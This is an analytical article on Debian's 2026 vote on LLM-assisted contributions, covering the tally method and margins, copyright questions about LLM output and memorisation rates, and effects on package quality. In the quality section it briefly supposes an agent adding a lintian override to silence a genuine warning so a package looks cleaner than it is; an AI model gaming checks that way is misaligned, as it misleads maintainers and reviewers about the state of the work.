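Developers signed each emailed ballot with their cryptographic key. The Secretary's statistics page, *LLM Usage in Debian*, counts the messages that survived each check:

| Stage | Messages left | Messages lost |
|---|---|---|
| Received | 575 | – |
| Decoded | 569 | 6 |
| Passed the signature check | 499 | 70 |
| Matched to Debian's directory of members | 499 | 0 |
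| Readable as a ballot, and tallied | 438 | 61 |

The 438 tallied ballots came from 425 people. The official count uses 425, so the other 13 were presumably ballots that voters later replaced. The first figure in the table, nearly 600, is the number of emails, not the number of developers who voted.

The losses add up to 137, the same as the number of rejection notices the software sent. According to the Secretary, most unreadable ballots are caused by a non-printing character, usually one that looks like a space. If a voter's key has expired, the software still counts the vote but can't send an encrypted acknowledgement. This is the usual reason acknowledgements go unsent, as three did in this vote.

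Someone who received a rejection notice before the deadline could correct the mistake and vote again. The 137 rejected messages therefore don't represent 137 lost votes, although the statistics don't show how many of the senders later cast a valid vote.

Debian routinely rejects some of the messages it receives in a vote, but it rejected 24% in 2026, compared with 9% (38 of 428) in the 2006 vote on the GNU Free Documentation License. The length of the 2026 ballot and the Secretary's correction of it on the first day of voting may have contributed to the higher share.

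Of Debian's 1,045 developers, 41% voted, and the views of the other 620 on LLMs are unknown. Turnout was higher in Debian's early years. In the 1999 leadership election, 208 of 347 developers (60%) voted, according to figures that Debian (2026) published with this year's leadership result. But the number of voters in 2026 was close to that in another divisive vote, the 2021 resolution on Richard Stallman, which drew 420 ballots according to Electorama, a website that recounts elections under different voting methods.

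### How one ballot enters the count

A voter writes a number beside each option, with 1 for the best. Options left blank rank equally, below every numbered option.

Hertzog's published ranking is a good example because it contains ties. He ranked choices 2 and 4 joint first, followed by choices 6 and 8, then choice 5, then None of the above. Choices 1, 3 and 7 shared last place.

Debian's software records a ballot as a row of characters, one for each option in ballot order. On the tally sheet for an earlier three-option vote, "112" means the voter ranked the first two options equally and the third below them, and "1-2" means the voter left the second blank. In the same notation, Hertzog's ranking is 515132524.

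The software then takes every possible pair of options and checks which one the voter ranked higher. Nine options make 36 pairs. If Hertzog voted as he wrote, his ballot added these votes to the totals:

| Option | Hertzog's rank | One vote over each of these |
|---|---|---|
| Choice 2 | 1 | 6, 8, 5, None, 1, 3, 7 |
| Choice 4 | 1 | 6, 8, 5, None, 1, 3, 7 |
| Choice 6 | 2 | 5, None, 1, 3, 7 |
| Choice 8 | 2 | 5, None, 1, 3, 7 |
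| Choice 5 | 3 | None, 1, 3, 7 |
| None of the above | 4 | 1, 3, 7 |
| Choices 1, 3 and 7 | 5 | – |

That makes 31 votes. He ranked the two options equally in each of the other five pairs, so his ballot counted for neither. Only the order matters, so writing 9 instead of 5 beside his last three choices would have had the same effect.

He ranked four other texts above choice 5, the winner, and ranked choice 5 above the remaining four options, including None of the above. His ballot therefore counted against choice 5 in four comparisons and for it in the other four.

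Adding up all 425 ballots this way gives two totals for each pair of choices. For example, 203 voters ranked choice 5 above choice 2, and 148 did the opposite. The remaining 74 ranked the two equally or left both blank.

These ties suggest which texts voters thought were alike. About a quarter of voters (108) tied choices 2 and 4, but only 27 tied choices 5 and 8. A tie can also mean that a voter disliked both choices, which probably explains many of the 124 ties between choices 1 and 3.

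### Quorum and majority

Before comparing the proposals with one another, the software drops any that fail either of two tests against None of the above.

The first is the quorum. Under the constitution, Q is half the square root of the number of developers, and a general resolution has a quorum of 3Q. With 1,045 developers, that gives:

3 × √1045 ÷ 2 ≈ 48.5

At least 49 people therefore had to rank a proposal above None of the above. This quorum measures support rather than turnout, so a proposal that few people find acceptable fails even if everybody votes. Because the quorum is based on the square root of the number of developers, it rose by only about 74% between 1999 and 2026, while the number of developers tripled. All eight proposals easily met the quorum, and even choice 1 was ranked above None of the above by 144 voters.

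The second test is the majority. The official count by Debian (2026) divides the number of voters who ranked a proposal above None of the above by the number who ranked it below:

| Choice | Above None | Below None | Ratio | Ratio needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 281 | 126 | 2.23 | More than 1 | Passed |
| 6 | 276 | 133 | 2.08 | More than 1 | Passed |
| 2 | 267 | 139 | 1.92 | More than 1 | Passed |
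| 4 | 259 | 146 | 1.77 | More than 1 | Passed |
| 8 | 225 | 176 | 1.28 | More than 1 | Passed |
| 7 | 213 | 192 | 1.11 | More than 1 | Passed |
| 3 | 176 | 230 | 0.77 | More than 1 | Failed |
| 1 | 144 | 257 | 0.56 | At least 3 | Failed |

Linuxiac correctly reported that choice 1, the ban in the Social Contract, did not reach its "required majority", but the choice would also have failed under a simple majority. Of the 401 voters who ranked it either above or below None of the above, 144 ranked it above. The three-to-one rule required 301, and a simple majority would have required 201.

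No proposal, including the winner, reached the three-to-one majority needed to add its text to the Social Contract.

### The comparisons between proposals

The next table gives the totals for all 36 pairs. Each number is how many voters ranked the row's option above the column's option. The options are listed in order of their results, rather than in ballot order as in the official table, so the larger total in each pair is always above the diagonal.

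| | 5 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 8 | 7 | None | 3 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **5** | – | 203 | 210 | 232 | 244 | 251 | 281 | 272 | 287 |
| **2** | 148 | – | 178 | 181 | 229 | 238 | 267 | 257 | 273 |
| **6** | 130 | 173 | – | 189 | 225 | 236 | 276 | 260 | 277 |
| **4** | 115 | 136 | 164 | – | 228 | 238 | 259 | 259 | 274 |
| **8** | 154 | 162 | 155 | 164 | – | 179 | 225 | 203 | 232 |
| **7** | 139 | 149 | 133 | 150 | 148 | – | 213 | 193 | 230 |
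| **None** | 126 | 139 | 133 | 146 | 176 | 192 | – | 230 | 257 |
| **3** | 127 | 125 | 118 | 133 | 124 | 132 | 176 | – | 213 |
| **1** | 115 | 111 | 108 | 118 | 92 | 95 | 144 | 88 | – |

Choice 5 beats choice 2 by 203 votes (first row) to 148 (second row). That margin of 55 is its smallest. It beats choice 6 by 80, choice 8 by 90, choice 7 by 112, and every other option by more than 112.

An option that beats every other option is called a Condorcet winner, and Debian's method always elects one if it exists. There may be no such winner, because majority preferences can form a cycle. Suppose one voter ranks three options A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so every option loses to another.

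The constitution deals with this using the Schwartz set. A defeat can be direct or run through a chain, as when A beats B and B beats C. An option is in the Schwartz set if it defeats, directly or through a chain, every option that defeats it in either way. In the example with three voters, all three options are in the set.

When options in the set defeat one another, the software ignores the weakest of those defeats and recalculates the set. The weakest defeat is the one with the fewest votes on the winning side. If two defeats tie, the one with more votes on the losing side is weaker. The software repeats this until no defeats remain within the set. If several options are left, the Project Leader chooses among them.

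None of this was necessary in the 2026 vote, because Choice 5 directly defeats every other option and is therefore the only member of the set. There are no circles among the other options either, because each option in the table beats all those below it. Debian's results graph shows the same defeats and margins.

The software had dropped choices 1 and 3 before this stage, but keeping them would have made no difference, because choice 3 beat only choice 1, and choice 1 lost to every other option, including None of the above.

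Ranking the options also kept similar proposals from splitting the vote. A developer who wanted the ban in choice 1 could put it first and still help choice 7 against choice 5 by ranking 7 above 5. If each developer had voted for a single option, supporters of a restrictive policy would have had to guess which of choices 1, 3 and 7 had the best chance.

### How close it was

Choice 5 was clearly ahead of most of its rivals, but it beat choice 2 by a smaller margin, 203 to 148. If 28 of those 203 voters, about 7% of everyone who voted, had ranked the two the other way round, choice 2 would have won that comparison by 176 to 175. Choice 2 beat every other option, so it would then have won the vote, giving Debian a policy with six conditions, including one on disclosure.

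Choice 2, which allowed LLM-assisted contributions under certain conditions, narrowly finished second. It beat choice 6, which encouraged people to avoid generative AI, by 178 to 173, so the order would have reversed if three voters had switched their preference between the two.

The design of a web page might have affected this small margin. *Debian General Resolution 2026/002*, the page that compared the proposals, could also generate a ballot. It gave every option a different rank, following ballot order unless the voter moved the columns, and voters who wanted ties had to edit the text themselves. Someone with no preference between choices 2 and 6 might therefore have ranked choice 2 higher by leaving the default order unchanged, and five such ballots would account for the whole margin. Nobody has published how many people used the generator.

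With the winning text excluded, permission with conditions and discouragement had almost equal support, so it is hard to claim that voters preferred permission. The narrow margin between the two didn't affect the winner, and second place has no official standing.

### Did developers reject a ban?

Pogorelec wrote in her headline that Debian developers "rejected an LLM ban". This is plainly true of choice 1 but less clear-cut for choice 7, which would have barred LLM output from direct contributions. Choice 7 beat None of the above by 213 to 192, and according to a note in Debian's constitution, voters find the options they rank above None of the above acceptable. Half of all voters therefore accepted a ban on LLM output, although a larger number preferred choice 5.

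At least 74 people found both choice 5 and choice 7 acceptable, although one forbids what the other permits. Only 139 people ranked choice 7 above choice 5, so at least 74 of the 213 who accepted choice 7 ranked choice 5 at least as high and must have accepted it too.

If choice 7 had been the only proposal and everyone had kept the same preferences, it would have passed, though eleven voters changing sides would have been enough to defeat it. People might well have voted differently on such a ballot, because ranking choice 7 above None of the above would have been a vote to adopt it. On the actual ballot, which had eight proposals, a voter could give it that ranking to show that it was tolerable, while relying on choice 5 or choice 2 to beat it.

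Voters also seem to have wanted the project to decide something. Hertzog described choice 5 as basically the status quo, which None of the above would also have left in place. Yet 251 people ranked choice 5 above choice 7, the ban, while only 192 ranked None of the above higher than choice 7. So at least 59 voters preferred a permissive statement to the ban but did not prefer having no statement to the ban.

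Choice 7 also beat choice 3 by 193 to 132, even though choice 3 would have let people submit LLM-written code if they disclosed it. Voters who disliked LLMs may have objected to choice 3's disciplinary measures or its rule about messages, or found its criticism of the technology too sweeping. The totals don't distinguish between these explanations.

### Percentages quoted after the vote

A blog post, *Will Debian succumb to the idiocy of its people?* (2026), quotes Nussbaum as saying that the community was split 64% to 36% between the winning option and the most popular "ban" option, which he identified as choice 7. The figures are right for voters who had a preference between the two:

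251 ÷ (251 + 139) ≈ 64%

Of the 425 voters, 59% preferred choice 5 to choice 7, 33% preferred choice 7, and the remaining 35 people ranked them equally. Most Debian developers did not vote, so those who preferred choice 5 make up 24% of the whole membership, and those who preferred choice 7 make up 13%.

The comparison between choice 7 and None of the above shows that 50% of voters would accept a ban. The 36% figure is only the share who preferred the ban to this particular alternative.

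Nussbaum also reported that the winner, choice 5, beat the most popular "discourage" option by 61% to 39%. Those percentages match choice 8, which lost to choice 5 by 244 votes to 154. But choice 6 also discouraged the use of generative AI, and it beat choice 8 by 225 to 155. Using choice 6 instead would have barely changed the percentages, since it lost to choice 5 by 62% to 38%.

The two proposals reached those percentages differently because Levsen's climate text (choice 8) divided voters more sharply than Frost's cautious one (choice 6). More voters preferred Levsen's text to the winner, Haber's neutral text (choice 5), with 154 doing so compared with 130 for Frost's, but more also ranked it below the winner. Frost's text tied with Haber's on 85 ballots, compared with 27 for Levsen's.

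Similarly, 276 voters found choice 6 acceptable and 281 found choice 5 acceptable. The result would be weak evidence that Debian's developers are enthusiastic about AI, because most voters could also have accepted a text that encouraged people to avoid it.

### First preferences and other ways of counting

The pairwise totals limit how many voters can have ranked each option alone in first place, but they don't give the exact numbers. Anyone who ranked choice 5 alone in first place must have ranked it above choice 2, and only 203 of the 425 voters did that, so fewer than half can have had choice 5 as their sole favourite. Likewise, at most 88 can have had choice 1 as their sole favourite, because no more than 88 ranked it above choice 3.

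These are upper limits, and the true numbers may be much lower. The totals also can't show whether voters formed distinct camps, because they count each pair of choices separately and don't link one person's preferences across pairs. For example, 139 people preferred choice 7 to choice 5 and 154 preferred choice 8 to choice 5, but these could be mostly the same people, so adding the two figures could count many of them twice.

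The tally sheet has one line per ballot, so readers can use it to find first preferences and camps. In a secret vote, it identifies each ballot by a code instead of a name, as Debian (2026) explained for this year's leadership election. Voters can use the code to confirm that the Secretary counted their ballot, but nobody else can tell whose it is.

Developers have used these sheets to check earlier results. After the 2015 leadership election, Jackson (2015), who later wrote choice 3, ran the published ballots through his own program. He posted its output, a fingerprint of the tally sheet and the exact version of the program so that others could repeat the calculation. He noted that he had not checked the Secretary's quorum.

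With complete ballots, people can also check whether another voting method would have chosen a different winner. Electorama did this for the 2021 vote on Stallman. The option to make no public statement won under Debian's method, and would also have won under a simple count of first preferences or instant-runoff voting, which eliminates the weakest option round by round. But a call for Stallman to resign from all his positions at the Free Software Foundation would have won under approval voting, which counts how many people find each option acceptable.

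Approval voting is the only other method that can be tested with the published 2026 totals, if ranking an option above "None of the above" counts as approving it. Choice 5 still wins, but by only five votes over choice 6. This isn't a reliable guide to the result of an actual approval vote, because people might have approved different options if they couldn't also rank them.

### Why voters preferred choice 5

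Pogorelec's headline also said that the developers had left disclosure voluntary. Choice 5 does, but the vote totals don't show that this is why it won.

Choices 5 and 6 encouraged disclosure without requiring it, while choices 2 and 4 said that contributors should disclose significant AI assistance or mark AI-assisted work. Choice 5 beat both choices 2 and 4. Choice 6 beat choice 4 by 189 to 164 but lost narrowly to choice 2. Since choices 5 and 6 treated disclosure the same way, voters must also have cared about other things, such as whether Debian should discourage the use of AI. Disclosure may still have mattered a great deal to some of them.

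Hertzog, for example, did not mention disclosure among his reasons for preferring four other texts to choice 5. He ranked two permissive texts first and the bans last, so nobody could tell from his ranking that he would have made AI disappear if he could.

The tally also doesn't show why 203 people ranked choice 5 above choice 2. Some may have wanted fewer conditions, or liked choice 5's more favourable view of the tools. Others may have liked that it took no position on whether AI output is subject to copyright.

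## Whether unsettled copyright is a reason to refuse LLM output

Debian requires clear licensing for everything it ships, but choice 5 takes no position on whether anyone can own LLM output or whether it derives from other people's work. Pogorelec pointed out that Debian now has to maintain both stances. She wrote that when a model reproduces code from a project with a restrictive licence, nothing in the output shows where the code came from.

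An LLM-written patch could raise three copyright problems, which developers often discussed as one. The patch may have no copyright owner, it may copy someone else's code, or the company that built the model may have broken the law by training it. Only copying would normally prevent Debian from distributing the patch.

### Can anyone own the output?

In the United States, copyright requires a human author. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled in 2025 that a work must be "authored in the first instance by a human being" (quoted in NYSBA's *Assessing Human Authorship in AI-Generated Works*). The Supreme Court declined to review the case on 2 March 2026, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). Stephen Thaler, who brought the case, had listed his AI system as the sole author of a picture and said he had neither prompted the system nor edited the result. The ruling therefore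 didn't settle how much a person must do to become the author.

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) takes the view that prompts alone don't currently give people enough control over the output to make them its authors. People can still own what they add to the output and any creative changes they make to it. Jason Allen is challenging this view over a picture he made with the image generator Midjourney. He used more than 600 prompts, and the office rejected his copyright application three times, according to the law firm McBrayer. In a January 2026 brief, the U.S. Copyright Office (2026) maintained that Midjourney's image was "not copyrightable", although Allen had revised it with other software before applying. The case was still pending in late May, when the law firm Faegre Drinker discussed it in *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office’s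 Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026).

EU law is similar. The EU's Court of Justice has held that copyright protects a work only if it is the author's own intellectual creation, which requires a person to make free and creative choices. In 2023 a Prague court applied this test to an image generated by DALL-E and found that nobody held copyright in it.

If a packager accepts an LLM's patch unchanged, probably nobody owns it in either place. This is no obstacle under the DFSG, because anyone may use, change and sell a patch that nobody owns. Debian's Policy Manual describes public domain software as "safe". Ts'o made the same comparison in February and added that a person who changes generated code can arguably claim copyright in the result. He also suggested that developers stop making legal arguments until a lawyer had advised them and specified which countries' laws the advice covered.

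If nobody owns the copyright in a patch, a packager who claims it in the copyright file may be making a false statement. Licences such as the GNU General Public License (GPL) rely on copyright to make people who distribute a program provide its source code. If an LLM wrote most of a program, a company could take the generated parts, improve them and keep the improvements secret. This hardly matters for a ten-line patch, but it could matter for software that Debian writes itself, such as lintian.

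Contracts can also restrict the use of output that nobody owns. Some AI companies' terms forbid customers to use output to build competing models. If such a term also applied to Debian's users, it would conflict with the DFSG, which don't let a licence exclude any field of work. But a contract normally binds only the people who agreed to it, so someone who downloads the package can ignore the term. The contributor is still bound by it and so has a good reason to read the terms, as choice 2 would have asked people to do.

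### Does the output copy someone's code?

Copying a substantial part of a protected program without permission is infringement, whichever tool someone uses. Good faith is no defence in the United States, though it can reduce the damages. Choice 5 makes the contributor responsible for the legal acceptability of their work, but that rule applies only between Debian and its contributors, so a copyright owner can still make a claim against others who distribute the package, such as the operators of Debian's mirror sites.

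Thorsten Glaser regarded all generative output as copying in this sense. In *Counter-Proposal -- Interpretation of DFSG on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* (2025), he compared a model to lossy compression followed by decompression, or to a compiler. He concluded that the output derives from the training data and the prompt, wherever these are original enough for copyright protection.

Christian Kastner, who later seconded choices 2 and 5, disagreed in a February exchange with Jonathan Dowland. Kastner wanted a meaningful relationship between the LLM's output and the work somebody claims to own. Dowland answered that the LLM was that relationship, a very complex mapping from input to output. Kastner replied that a model draws on statistics from a massive number of inputs, and that it can write a simple loop because its training data contained billions of them, not because of any single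 one. He would accept that there was a problem if someone could show a mapping from their file `foo.c` to his file `bar.c`, and he acknowledged that models had reproduced training material in practice.

Kastner's account is closer to how courts decide infringement. Courts compare the two works, and a very general connection between them isn't enough. Glaser's comparison with compression describes well what happens when a model does reproduce a particular text.

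In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled on such a case. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, had sued OpenAI because simple prompts made its models return the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. The court found that the models themselves contained copies of the lyrics and that returning them to users was a further infringement. A week earlier, a London court applying British law had held that an image model was not an infringing copy, because it didn't store the training pictures. Neither decision makes output infringing when it doesn't resemble a protected work.

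The best-known US case about code ended differently, but it concerned a narrower claim. Anonymous contributors to GitHub, a code-hosting site, complained that OpenAI's and Microsoft's models produced code similar to theirs without their names and copyright notices, and sued under a law against removing such information. The Ninth Circuit, an appeals court, rejected the claim on 16 September 2026, according to *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim* (Mullin, 2026). Mullin was writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that had filed a brief on the winning side. The contributors hadn't sued for copyright infringement itself, so the ruling doesn't permit packagers to submit code that a model has copied.

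### How often models reproduce code

Measured rates vary enormously, mainly because researchers have tested models in different ways.

In 2021 Albert Ziegler of GitHub studied 453,780 Python suggestions that Copilot had made to GitHub's own employees. He searched them automatically for long overlaps with the training data, then sorted the matches by hand. He found 41 genuine cases of recitation, about one in every 11,000 suggestions. Each of the 41 passages appeared in at least ten different files, and one was the text of the GPL. The study measured ordinary use, but GitHub sells Copilot and so had an interest in a low figure. Most of the suggestions were also short, which left little room for copying.

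Weiwei Xu and colleagues used a harder test in *LiCoEval* (2024). They gave 14 models the opening lines and descriptions of functions from open source projects and asked them to write the functions. They counted an answer as copying only if it was too similar to the original for independent creation to be plausible. Even the best-performing models copied in 0.88% to 2.01% of cases, and most models were bad at naming the correct licence. At those rates, an agent that wrote 500 such functions would copy about four to ten of them.

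In *Traces of Memorisation in Large Language Models for Code* (2024), Ali Al-Kaswan and colleagues chose passages of training data that looked easy to extract, gave models the beginning of each and checked whether they produced the rest. CodeGen-Mono-16B completed 47% of the passages. Larger models memorised more, and all the models were more likely to memorise blocks of data than ordinary code.

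A packager who asks for a patch in their own words is using the model more as GitHub's employees did than as someone trying to extract memorised text would. The risk of copying is greater if they ask for a standard algorithm or a clone of a named program. All these models are much older than the agents people used in late 2026, so the figures are a poor guide to current rates. Agents write far more code at a time than the first version of Copilot did, which creates more opportunities for copying even if the rate per function has fallen.

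Much packaging work also gives little basis for a copyright claim. A line that tells Debian which library a program needs has to look much the same whoever writes it, and copyright doesn't protect such lines. A long installation script involves more choices, so copyright is more likely to protect it. If an LLM copied one from another Debian package, the original would already have a free licence, and the maintainer could often solve the problem by adding the missing notice. If the LLM copied code from a proprietary program, the maintainer would have to remove it.

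### Was the training lawful?

US law allows some copying without permission as "fair use", depending on factors such as the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original. In June 2025 two federal judges in California applied this test to LLMs. William Alsup held that Anthropic's training on books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not, and Anthropic later settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion. Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the plaintiffs had presented too little evidence of harm, but he thought training would be illegal in many other cases, since a model could flood the market with competing works.

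Alsup rejected that theory of harm, but Law360's *IP Notebook* still called it unsettled in September 2026. The same month, another federal appeals court, the Third Circuit, held that the legal search company ROSS Intelligence had not made fair use of case summaries from Westlaw, a legal database, when it trained a competing product on them. The court distinguished ROSS's tool from generative AI, so the decision doesn't settle the matter for LLMs. Harfield (2026), in *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026*, counted eight new AI copyright lawsuits that month.

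EU copyright law has an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of works. Anyone with lawful access to a work may copy it for this purpose unless the owner has opted out in a machine-readable way. Glaser argued in February that the exception covers training a model to discover trends, but not using one to produce output, which would need either an explicit licence or a model trained only on public domain works.

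The Munich court agreed with part of this, holding that the exception didn't cover lyrics stored in a model. Glaser's conclusion goes further, but a packager needs an exception or a licence only if the output reproduces something that copyright protects. His argument therefore applies to a function reproduced from the training data but not to an original one, unless all output derives from that data.

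A ruling against an AI company would therefore not automatically affect a packager's patch. Authors could claim damages from the company, and a court might order it to destroy the model. No court in the US decisions described here held that an output infringed merely because the training did. Developers may still object to benefiting from unlawful training, but that objection is ethical, like Russ Allbery's argument about consent.

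### Equal strictness

Matthias Geiger argued in choice 1 that Debian already refuses human work with an unclear legal status and should not make an exception for LLMs. The principle is sound, and nobody on the other side asked for an exception. Under the text Debian adopted, existing licensing policies apply whatever tool someone uses. The two sides disagree about what it means to treat LLM output and human work equally.

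When Debian refuses a human contribution, it usually has a particular reason, such as a missing licence or a file that somebody else evidently wrote. Otherwise it accepts the contributor's word that the work is theirs. Geiger wrote that the Policy Manual and the DFSG require "absolute clarity", but neither document uses that phrase. Under the manual, anyone in doubt about a copyright should ask on the debian-legal mailing list. If Debian treated LLM output the same way, it would investigate suspicious output and refuse whatever remained in doubt.

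Geiger can reply that a contributor's word is less reliable when an LLM wrote the contribution. People generally know whether they copied a function from another program, but someone who prompts a model may not know whether its output was copied. This difference is real, and the clause in choice 5 about material that contributors "cannot reasonably justify" provides no way to deal with it. A contributor can search for distinctive passages or use a tool that blocks matches with public code, but neither method will find code that was never public.

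Ts'o thought developers were holding LLMs to a much higher standard than people. Students learn from textbooks whose examples may not be freely licensed. Experienced programmers may have read the source of proprietary systems such as Solaris and AIX in earlier jobs, and he hoped Debian would not exclude them for it.

His comparison shows that exposure to non-free code doesn't make everything a programmer writes illegal. But some free software projects exclude people for it. Wine, a program that runs Windows software on Linux, refuses contributions from anyone who has seen Microsoft's source code for Windows. Wine's developers reimplement Windows, which makes accidental copying more likely and a lawsuit more dangerous. Debian could follow this example by refusing LLM output for code that closely imitates a proprietary program, while still accepting it for a changelog.

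### Forbidding now and relaxing later

Dowland wanted Debian to decide before the courts did. He wrote that the risks of accepting LLM output might be unknown and that Debian should avoid a "fruit of the poisoned tree" situation later. It might be safer, he argued, to forbid some LLM output now and relax the rule later than to allow it now and forbid it later. A resolution could record the project's current position, which later resolutions could refine or overturn.

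The phrase comes from US criminal law, where courts may exclude evidence the police found through an illegal search. Copyright law has no equivalent rule against everything made with an unlawfully trained model. But Dowland's practical argument doesn't depend on such a rule. Once thousands of packages contain generated code, Debian could find that code very difficult to identify and replace. Old versions would also survive on installation discs and in distributions such as Ubuntu.

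Kastner argued that the risk was low because court rulings had so far mostly favoured the LLM companies and large corporations were openly advertising how much they used LLMs for development. He inferred that the corporations' cautious legal departments saw no meaningful risk.

That is some evidence, but companies are in a different position from volunteers. They can pay lawyers and settle claims, and AI vendors promise to defend many of their business customers against copyright lawsuits. Companies also keep much of their code private, so the owner of a copied function may never see it, whereas anyone can search Debian's source code.

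Dowland also noted that Debian judges new licences without waiting for a court to test them. But developers can read a licence and compare it with the DFSG, whereas whether a patch contains copied code depends on the facts of that patch. When developers make a general decision on LLM output, they can only weigh how common copying is and how much harm it would do.

Dowland had also raised the possibility of an LLM trained only on free software with compatible licences. Ts'o considered this impractical because a model needs a very large amount of ordinary text to interpret a request in plain English. That text includes mailing-list archives, where the licence of a code fragment is often unclear. Even with suitable training data, the model would have to include the required copyright notices whenever it reproduced code.

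The case for caution is stronger for large generated programs than for other LLM-assisted work. A temporary ban on such programs would avoid much of the cleanup that Dowland feared, and would give up less than a ban on all assistance. Choice 7 suited his argument better than choice 1, whose ban would have been much harder to repeal.

### The same risk from upstream

Debian would also ship LLM output from upstream under every proposal on the ballot. Allbery had raised this in the 2024 discussion. He wrote that if a court found that AI output infringed copyright, Debian would face the problem in upstream software too, and direct contributions would probably not be the most significant part of it. He doubted that Debian could even detect which upstream projects used AI. He therefore preferred to wait and treat violations as ordinary bugs, hoping the law would be clearer by the time a specific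 case forced a decision.

Glaser was willing to also apply his rule on non-free models to upstream code. Burchardt had objected that this would ban the Linux kernel, Python and LLVM, and he thought it would probably keep them out of the non-free area too. He asked how Glaser planned to deal with that and sarcastically suggested shutting down Debian as the alternative.

Burchardt's objection is enough to reject the rule as a policy for a working distribution. Debian can't run without a kernel, and Ts'o reported that the maintainers of the kernel's long-term versions already used LLM-based tools to resolve conflicts when they copied fixes into older releases. Glaser could still be right about copyright, since a legal problem can be real even if it is inconvenient. But if he was right, Debian would share the problem with almost every company that uses Linux, and legislators and copyright owners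 would be under great pressure to solve it.

Critics of a ban also used the upstream argument against choices 1 and 7, where it is weaker. Both proposals exempted upstream software, as does Gentoo's ban, according to a reply to Nussbaum's draft. Either proposal would have reduced Debian's risk without eliminating it, which could still be worthwhile. Upstream developers choose the licence for their own code and are the obvious people to ask about its origin, but nobody is in a better position than Debian to check code from its own contributors.

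The reduction would have been small, however, because most of Debian's code comes from upstream. Packaging files are a small part of the total and contain a lot of routine text. Copyright alone is therefore a weak reason to ban LLMs from packaging, though it is a stronger reason to check LLM-written programs that Debian develops itself.

Allbery's approach works better, as long as somebody notices a violation. Owners of proprietary code can search Debian's published source, and a maintainer who receives a credible complaint can remove a patch within days. The approach would work less well if hundreds of similar complaints arrived at once.

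### What counts as source code

Bdale Garbee, who seconded choice 5, raised a different licensing question, asking what the source code is when someone creates a program by prompting an LLM. The Debian Free Software Guidelines require a program to include its source code but don't define the term. Developers often borrow the GPL's definition, which is the preferred form of a work for making modifications. If that form is the prompt, a package that contains only the resulting code would be incomplete.

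Lucas Nussbaum's choice 2 would have allowed contributions generated entirely by an LLM, and none of its six conditions required contributors to provide the prompts. Choice 5 doesn't require this either.

Debian's developers discussed a similar case in 2015, when they argued about a file that a machine might originally have generated. Charles Plessy (2015) wrote that its origin no longer mattered, because the file itself now looked like the preferred form for modification. In the same discussion, *Source files* (2015), a participant argued that a form nobody has any longer can't be the preferred one. Someone else gave the uncomfortable example of an author who releases only a compiled program and loses the sole copy of the code five years later, which would make the compiled program the source. Another worry was that authors might falsely claim to have lost their code.

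A prompt also differs from the input to a compiler. *Preferred form of modification* (gf2p8affineqb, March 2026), a comment on the news site LWN, argues that other tools have formal semantics, so a change to the input has a predictable local effect. Nobody can predict how an LLM's output will change when the prompt changes. The same prompt may also produce different code next year, after the company has replaced the model.

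The GPL defines source code as the preferred form of a work for making modifications. For most packages, that is the generated code. If a maintainer asks an agent for a build script and later fixes a line by hand, they edit the script, not the conversation that produced it. But if a developer keeps a detailed specification, changes only that, and has an agent rewrite the whole program for every release, the specification probably counts as part of the source. As agents get better at rewriting whole programs, more developers may work this way, and Debian may have to ask for the specification even if it never asks for ordinary prompts.

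### Rulings and incidents that would change the answer

If Allen won and prompts could make someone an author, packagers would own more of their LLM-written work and could license it in the usual way. This would make only a limited difference to Debian, which can already distribute that work if nobody owns it.

A ruling that LLM output derives from the training data even when it doesn't resemble any particular work would be far more serious. It would support Glaser's theory, and contributors could no longer justify generated code by checking it for copied passages. If the ruling came from the EU's Court of Justice, it would bind courts in every member state, unlike the Munich decision. A ruling like this would also affect upstream software, so banning direct contributions would solve little of the problem.

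A single incident could have more influence on Debian's own rules. Suppose a company found several hundred lines of its proprietary code in a Debian tool, and the contributor said an LLM had written them. Debian could remove the lines, but other developers would want to know what else the contributor had submitted and which model had produced it.

Even a weak copyright claim can be expensive to fight. In 2003 the software company SCO sued IBM, alleging that it had put Unix code into Linux, and the litigation lasted until 2021. Linux survived, but SCO also sued companies that merely used it. Debian's volunteers have much less money for lawyers than IBM, so after a credible threat of a lawsuit they might reasonably restrict large generated contributions before a court rules on the claim.

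## Whether LLM use harms quality, reviewers and newcomers

In choice 1, Matthias Geiger made three practical claims against LLMs. He said that they produce bad packages, exhaust reviewers and keep newcomers from learning. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 best supports the claim about reviewers. The claim about quality is weaker now that agents can test much of what they write. Experiments suggest that the effect on newcomers depends on how they use an LLM.

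### Faults that tests catch and faults they miss

In the text of choice 1, Geiger predicted faults in LLM-written packages, including "watch files that do not work, overrides out of context, imaginary copyright". He argued that an LLM can't know whether its output is correct, because it only produces likely combinations of its training data.

An agent can make up for some of this by running the same checks as a careful packager. A watch file specifies where Debian's tools should look for new upstream releases, so the agent can run them and see whether they find the latest one. Lintian reports many outdated conventions. Overrides are harder to check. An override makes lintian ignore a warning and is meant for warnings that don't apply to the package, so an agent that uses one to silence a genuine warning makes the package look cleaner than it is. Geiger's warning still holds for invented copyright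 data, which these checks can miss and which is more serious than a broken watch file.

Geiger did not name a package with these faults, so readers can't check his account. The sources he cited on accuracy are about LLMs in general, and one is a 2023 article on chatbots' hallucinations. On the other side, Nussbaum relied on what colleagues had told him privately about using LLMs for Debian work, which readers can't check either.

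In February, Theodore Ts'o gave a checkable example from the Linux kernel, a series of 61 patches that changed how the kernel stores inode numbers, which identify files. An LLM generated most of the series and a senior kernel developer checked it. A person could have made the same changes with search and replace, trial builds and fixes for the resulting warnings, but more slowly. The task suited an LLM because it was repetitive and the compiler would catch many of the mistakes. The example shows what an expert can do with an LLM, which Geiger had partly conceded, but not what a newcomer can do.

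Pogorelec cited a 2025 analysis in which the security company OX Security examined more than 300 code repositories, 50 of which used AI coding tools. The company found that LLM-written code was no worse per line than other code, but that the amount of it was a problem.

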